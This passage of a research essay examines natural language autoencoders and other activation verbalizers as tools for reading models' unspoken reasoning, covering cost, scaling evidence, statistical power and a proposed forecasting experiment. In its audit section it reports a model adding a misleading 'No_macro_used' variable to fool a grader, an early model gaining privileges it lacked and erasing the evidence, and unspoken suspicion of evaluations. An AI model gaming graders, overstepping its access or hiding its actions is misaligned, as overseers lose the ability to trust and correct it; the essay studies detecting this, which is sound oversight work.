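| 0.81 | 4,608 | 12 days |
| 0.91 | 36,864 | 96 days |

So gaining the last 0.2 of FVE would take more than 60 times as much training as the whole run so far. If a developer doubled the training steps every year, FVE would rise linearly, by about 0.03 a year, while unspoken reasoning grows exponentially. Better methods could raise FVE for the same amount of training or make it rise faster as training increases, which seems more promising than training for longer.

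This calculation can't give a value for $T_V$, because FVE and revealed reasoning may grow at very different rates. The details of a model's calculation probably account for little of an activation's variation, so the last few hundredths of FVE might reveal a lot. But FVE could also rise while the verbalizer reveals less, since longer training made Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs worse at naming methods for maths problems even as their reconstructions kept improving.

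Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prepared copies of Opus 4.6 for question answering by training them to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before an activation. These copies were often competitive with ones that started from an NLA, and they took less compute. But more of this training didn't always help. On a test about hints, copies trained on 2 or 3 million passages tried to recite the preceding text instead of answering the question.

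### What they cost to use

Developers don't have to train a new NLA for every version of a model, because NLAs mostly carry over to lightly fine-tuned copies. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found the transfer weakest for the largest model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their NLAs from early stages of a Claude model's post-training. These NLAs seem to work on other versions of the model, though the researchers didn't study this closely. Starting early leaves time to have an NLA ready before the model's release.

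Reducing the compute needed to run the NLA is harder. At 500 tokens per activation, a matched verbalizer must generate about 500 times as many tokens to describe a whole reply as the target generated to write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that describing every token during a frontier model's reinforcement learning is infeasible, whereas linear probes and sparse autoencoders might be feasible at that scale. A verbalizer one-tenth the size of the target would need only roughly 50 times the compute the target used to write the reply, but it would no longer be a copy of the target.

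The compute needed to run a verbalizer affects the share of a model's reasoning that researchers can read, and a test on single activations doesn't show this effect. A verbalizer might reveal 50% of the reasoning at each position where researchers use it. But if they only have enough compute to use it on one position in a hundred, they will miss most of the reasoning unless they know where to look.

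### Use in audits of frontier models

Despite these costs, Anthropic has applied NLAs to some of its most capable models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their use on Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's output did not mention. Anthropic's system card for the model, its public safety report, has separate sections on unspoken awareness of graders and of evaluations.

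Bazzani and Mossing mention two other cases. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it hadn't been given and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find transcripts in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

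These cases show that a developer can train an NLA for a frontier model and get useful leads from it. As selected examples, they are weak evidence of accuracy. We don't know how many descriptions were misleading or how much relevant reasoning the NLAs left out.

Other evidence supports some of the leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA's descriptions referred to that language well before the model began to use it. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method, which traces which internal features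 influence an output, pointed to the same explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness across sets of transcripts. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model suspected a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary internal coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. The share rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was being tested, and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

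That is good evidence that the measure moves in the right direction, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it is calibrated. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did. The random sample often missed the short passage in which the model expressed its suspicion, and descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it either.

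The same uncertainty would affect comparisons between model generations. If the rate rose from 15% for one model to 30% for the next, the newer model might suspect tests twice as often, or its NLA might reveal that suspicion twice as often. Only the second would be progress in $V$. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where they know what the model believes.

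## How well do the current data support a forecast?

The current data are enough to expect some improvement with model size on simple content, but not to estimate a rate or predict results for newer models. Eight comparisons hold the model family, training recipe and amount of training data roughly fixed. The larger model did better in six of them, but none covers more than four sizes and none compares model generations.

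### The best-controlled comparison of sizes

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, applied one method to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They left the language model unchanged and trained only an adapter, which converts an activation $h$ before the model receives it in place of a word:

$$f(h) = Wh + b$$

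Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The model then completes the sentence "The meaning of x is", with the converted activation in place of "x".

The activations represented 49,637 Wikipedia topics. The researchers computed them the same way as Lindsey's concept vectors, from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the topic. They tested each adapter on topics outside its training data. A description counted as correct if a text-matching model ranked the right topic among the 100 closest to the description.

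The score rose steadily with model size, while the same models without an adapter stayed below 2%. To check whether the rise only reflected a gain in general ability, Pepper and colleagues had each model describe the topics directly, without naming them. Scores on this baseline levelled off at an intermediate size, and the gap between them and the adapter scores narrowed but did not close.

This is good evidence that larger models can express more of what a simple activation represents. However, every prompt names its topic, so text inversion is enough to identify it, and a reader with access to the prompt would rarely be wrong. The adapter also grows with the model, and its greater capacity may explain some of the improvement. $W$ has about 16.8 million entries when activations contain 4,096 numbers, and about 67 million when they contain 8,192.

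In a second comparison, Pepper and colleagues described sparse-autoencoder features in two Llama models, had each model write short texts to fit the descriptions of its own features, and checked whether those features became active. With their simplest adapter, the feature became active for 59.2% of texts with the 8B model and 66.8% with the 70B model. Without any training, the rate rose more, from 36.4% to 48.1%. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first because the features came from different autoencoders and the larger model may have written better test texts.

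### Twenty comparisons across size or generation

In the table, "controlled" means that the models belong to one family and that the researchers used the same training recipe and amount of data for each, or did no training. Compute still rises with model size in these cases.

| Method and test | Models | What else varied | Result for larger or newer models | Sample | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
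| Patchscopes: named entities | Vicuna 7B, 13B | Little | Better | 400 names | Yes |
| Patchscopes: named entities | Pythia 6.9B, 12B | Little | Worse | 400 names | Yes |
| SelfIE: text game | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, 13B, 70B | Ability to follow the format | Better, but similar among well-formed answers | 12,900 examples | Yes |
| LatentQA: loss and personas | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B; 70B for loss only | Release, perhaps relative depth of the layer | Better | 500 instructions; 25 personas per list | Yes |
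| SAEVerbalizer: feature descriptions | Gemma-3 1B, 4B | Little | Better | 12,000 training examples per model | Yes |
| Pepper and colleagues: topics | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Size of the adapter | Better | Held-out part of 49,637 topics | Yes |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer*: larger target | Gemma-3 4B, 12B, both with Qwen3-4B | Little | About equal | 1,500 questions | Yes |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer*: larger verbalizer | Qwen3 0.6B, 4B, 8B, 14B, all for Llama-3.1-8B | Little | Better | 1,500 questions | Yes |
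| Pepper and colleagues: autoencoder features | Llama 8B, 70B | Release, autoencoder, batch size | Better | 4,541 features for the 8B model | No |
| Patchscopes: larger verbalizer | Vicuna 7B read by 7B or 13B | Match between target and verbalizer | Better | 400 names | No |
| Trained feature descriptions: larger verbalizer | Llama-3.1-8B read by 8B or 70B | Match, added projection | Worse | 1,550 features | No |
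| Injected concepts | Nine Claude models | Size, generation, post-training | Two most capable did best; no clear order among the rest | 50 trials per setting | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues: invented biographies | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Family, number format, batch size, recipe | Unclear; Haiku did best | 100 people, six facts each | No |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: NLAs | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Generation, training steps, compute per step | Opus lowest on FVE, best on four of five tests | Three models | No |
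| NLAs: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B | Family, training | Smallest did worst; other two about equal | 45 solved problems for each of the larger two | No |
| NLAs: secret words | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Llama-3.3-70B | Family, training | No clear order; Gemma pair about equal | 96 transcripts and three words per model | No |
| *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*: reuse on fine-tuned copies | The same four models | Family, effect of fine-tuning | Worst for the largest | 20 copies per model, ten prompts of each kind | No |
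| The same study: NLAs rewarded for naming secrets | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B | Family | Smaller model gained more | Seven copies for Qwen | No |
| NLAs: FVE | Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3.6-27B | Family, warm start, training code | Newer model higher | One run each | No |
| Oracles, NLAs and autoencoders as aids to a predictor | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-27B | Family | No gain for either | Thousands of behaviours | No |

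Six of the eight controlled comparisons favour the larger model, which is a weak majority. If each result were a coin toss, six or more would favour it about 14% of the time. The SelfIE improvement is also doubtful because it nearly disappears among well-formed answers.

The controlled comparisons also measure different things. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* changes the target in one experiment and the verbalizer in the other. The other six comparisons change both at once. Four cover only two sizes, so they can show a difference but not the shape of a trend.

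LatentQA reports only a loss for the 70B model, which may be a poor measure of how well the verbalizer reads activations. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, Pepper and colleagues found that about 85% of the reduction in loss from their best adapter came from a vector $b$ that is the same for every activation. Because $b$ does not vary, it mostly helps the model match what a typical answer looks like.

### How many questions does one comparison need?

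The mathematics test of NLAs shows how little a small sample can reveal. For the 45 problems that each model solved, the NLA for Gemma singled out the model's answer 42% of the time and the one for Llama 44%. If $p$ is the typical success rate and $n$ the number of problems per model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 0.57}{45}} \approx 0.104$$

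The standard error is the typical gap that chance alone would produce between two equally good verbalizers. By convention, a gap is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. Here the threshold is about 20 points, so a real advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected.

Even a real advantage of 20 points would reach significance only about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a real difference of the chosen size $d$ would reach significance in 80% of repeated experiments. This takes another 0.84 standard errors:

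$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a difference of 5 points, $n$ is about 1,500 problems per model. Since Gemma and Llama solved only 15% and 18% of the full set, researchers would need to start with 8,000 to 10,000 problems of similar difficulty to get 1,500 solved ones. Using the same problems for both models lowers $n$. If the two verbalizers were both right or both wrong on 80% of them, about 630 shared problems would be enough.

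Repeated questions about the same thing add less information than they seem to. The secret-word test has 96 transcripts per model but only three words, and some words are easier to find than others. If $m$ transcripts share each word and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample is

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 32 transcripts per word and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 96 transcripts carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding words would help much more than adding transcripts per word.

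Karvonen and colleagues used 600 facts about 100 people, which was enough to detect fairly small differences between their oracles. But because of the study's design, they couldn't separate the effect of model size from the effects of model family and training.

### How many models does a trend need?

The number of models limits a forecast regardless of the number of questions. A line can always be drawn through two points, so two models can't show whether the trend is linear. Fitting a line to three points leaves one degree of freedom for checking the fit, since the slope and starting level use up the other two.

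With one degree of freedom, even a steep line is weak evidence, because three unrelated scores often fall close to a line by chance. The next table shows how close the fit must be for the slope to differ significantly from zero.

| Number of models | Degrees of freedom | Slope must exceed its standard error by a factor of | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.950 |
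| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.811 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.707 |

The three Claude NLAs therefore can't establish a trend, even apart from their different training budgets and the models' undisclosed sizes.

Four models can be enough if they fit a line very closely, as the Qwen3 verbalizers in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* do. Their score for shared wording (ROUGE-L) rises by about 0.012 each time the verbalizer doubles in size, with a correlation of 0.998. Extending this line by three doublings, from 14 to 112 billion parameters, gives a score of 0.332. The uncertainty of such a prediction is

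$$\text{SE}_\text{pred} = s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of the $m$ scores from the line, the $x_i$ are the sizes on a logarithmic scale, $\bar x$ is their average and $x_0$ is the size to predict. The last term grows as the prediction moves away from the data. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.318 to 0.346.

That forecast is precise, but it doesn't show whether verbalizers improve as the models they interpret become more capable. The target stays at 8 billion parameters throughout, so the line shows only how larger verbalizers perform on a small model. The questions are all about the input text, and the interval depends on the trend staying linear well beyond the largest verbalizer tested.

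The larger Gemma target scored 0.003 higher on ROUGE-L than the smaller one. This difference could easily be noise, since the margin of error was about 0.010 in a different comparison on the same 1,500 questions.

### Why generation is harder to study than size

Researchers can compare model sizes within one release because the models usually have similar training data and design. A new generation changes the data, the post-training and often the architecture at once. If its verbalizer does better, the activations may be easier to interpret, or the model may just refuse to answer less often. Newer training data may also include published verbalizer tests or discussions of them.

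There are also fewer model generations than sizes to compare, because a developer can release six sizes in one day but needs years to produce six generations. The public interface for closed models such as Claude returns text but not activations, so outsiders can't run the experiment on them, and the evidence has to come from the developer.

Open model families offer a partial solution. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both include models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so researchers could train verbalizers identically on both releases and compare them at equal model size. This would measure the combined effect of everything that changed between the releases. A forecast can use that effect without separating its causes, but only if future generations change in similar ways, which may not happen if developers start training models differently.

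### How a study of sparse autoencoders varied model size

Research on sparse autoencoders includes a controlled study at frontier scale. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) used a series of increasingly large models available to them inside OpenAI. The models shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and their pretraining compute varied roughly a millionfold.

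The researchers took activations from five-sixths of the way through each model and used the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from 32 active features. They varied $n$, the autoencoder's total number of features, and measured the reconstruction error $L$, which equals 1 minus the FVE.

Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features helped them less. Leaving out a floor that the error never falls below, the relationship has the form

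$$L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

and the exponent $\beta$ is smaller for larger models. For illustration, halving the error takes 32 times as many features if $\beta$ is 0.2, but 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.

Compute has strongly diminishing returns too. For GPT-4, with $C$ as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain it, Gao and colleagues found

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

The error never falls below 0.09 on this curve, and halving the part above 0.09 takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. The details missing from the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. Replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

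These laws don't carry over to verbalizers. An autoencoder starts with no knowledge of language, and researchers choose its size independently of the model it interprets, whereas a matched verbalizer inherits its target's size and knowledge. Verbalizers also have no equivalent of $n$. Most of their tests measure whether the text is correct, not how well it reconstructs an activation.

The limit of 32 active features resembles the length limit on an NLA's description, since both restrict how much an explanation can contain. The activations of larger models might therefore also be harder for NLAs to reconstruct, which would be consistent with the lower FVE for Opus 4.6. Researchers could test this by training NLAs with several length limits at each model size.

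### An experiment that would support a forecast

Researchers could test a forecast by fitting a trend to verbalizer performance on the five smaller Qwen3 models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters) and publishing a prediction for the 32B model before testing it. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) is a precedent for comparing five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, though it did not study verbalizers. It used the same texts, layer-selection rule and analysis at every size, and ran three sizes in higher numerical precision as a check. The patterns it studied were present at every size but showed no steady trend.

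Each target would have two activation oracles, a matched one and one built from Qwen3-8B with an adapter for that target. Comparing the Qwen3-8B oracles across targets would show the effect of the target, and comparing them with the matched oracles would show what a larger verbalizer adds. Every oracle would be trained on the same number of examples.

Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results from a layer 62% of the way through Qwen3-8B, but warn that the best depth may differ between models. The researchers should therefore search the same relative depths and learning rates at every model size, using separate validation questions.

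Training with several random seeds would show how much scores vary between runs. Bauer and colleagues used three seeds. Five runs of one setup in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had validation losses within 0.003 of one another, but accuracy on harder tests may vary more.

Three tests would cover different kinds of information:

- **Invented biographies.** One fine-tuned copy of each target can learn facts about 1,500 people, which provides enough independent questions to detect a 5-point difference. Giving each answer to about 100 people, far more than in the version by Karvonen and colleagues, would also allow a linear probe to estimate how much information the activations contain.
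- **Secret words.** Fifty words would be far better than three, and every target should learn the same words.
- **Writers' native languages.** Essays of the kind used in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* contain clues to the answer, so this test measures whether activations add anything to a text that a reader can already analyse.

The text-only baseline would be a copy of each target, trained the same way as the oracle but on the text instead of the activations. A second control would give the oracle activations from the wrong example, to measure how often it can guess the answer from the question alone. The researchers should also confirm that every target can state the invented facts when asked directly, since a poor score could otherwise just mean that the target learned them poorly.

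The compute required would be modest. Karvonen and colleagues needed roughly 1.3 chip-hours per billion parameters. At that rate, five seeds of all the oracles and text-only copies would take about 1,100 chip-hours, excluding the search for settings and the fine-tuning of the targets. That is about twice what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for one NLA for Gemma-3-27B. Five seeds of NLAs at all six sizes would take about 6,300 chip-hours.

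Suppose the matched oracles' gains over text at the first five sizes are 8, 11, 15, 17 and 21 points. A line fitted to these gains rises by 2.8 points per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.5. It predicts a gain of 23 points for the 32B model. The interval for that prediction is wide, from about 20 to 27, even though all five gains lie within 1 point of the line.

The result would support improvement if the interval for the slope lies entirely above zero and the 32B model's gain falls within or above the predicted range. It would count against improvement if the slope is clearly smaller than a minimum set in advance, such as 1 point per doubling, even if raw accuracy rises. A 32B result below the predicted range would count against extending the trend to larger models. An interval that includes both zero and a useful rate of improvement would be inconclusive.

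If the gain rises for the matched oracles but not for the fixed one, the improvement probably comes from stronger verbalizers or from the match with the target. If it rises equally for both, larger targets are probably easier to interpret. If it rises only for the fixed oracle, that suggests a problem in training the larger verbalizers, since a matched oracle should have at least as good access to its target's encoding as the fixed one.

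A successful prediction would support a forecast for somewhat larger models of the same generation. To extend the forecast to new generations, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on later releases, and for closed models the developers would have to run it. To find out whether verbalizers keep pace with their targets, researchers would also have to measure how much unspoken reasoning each target does.
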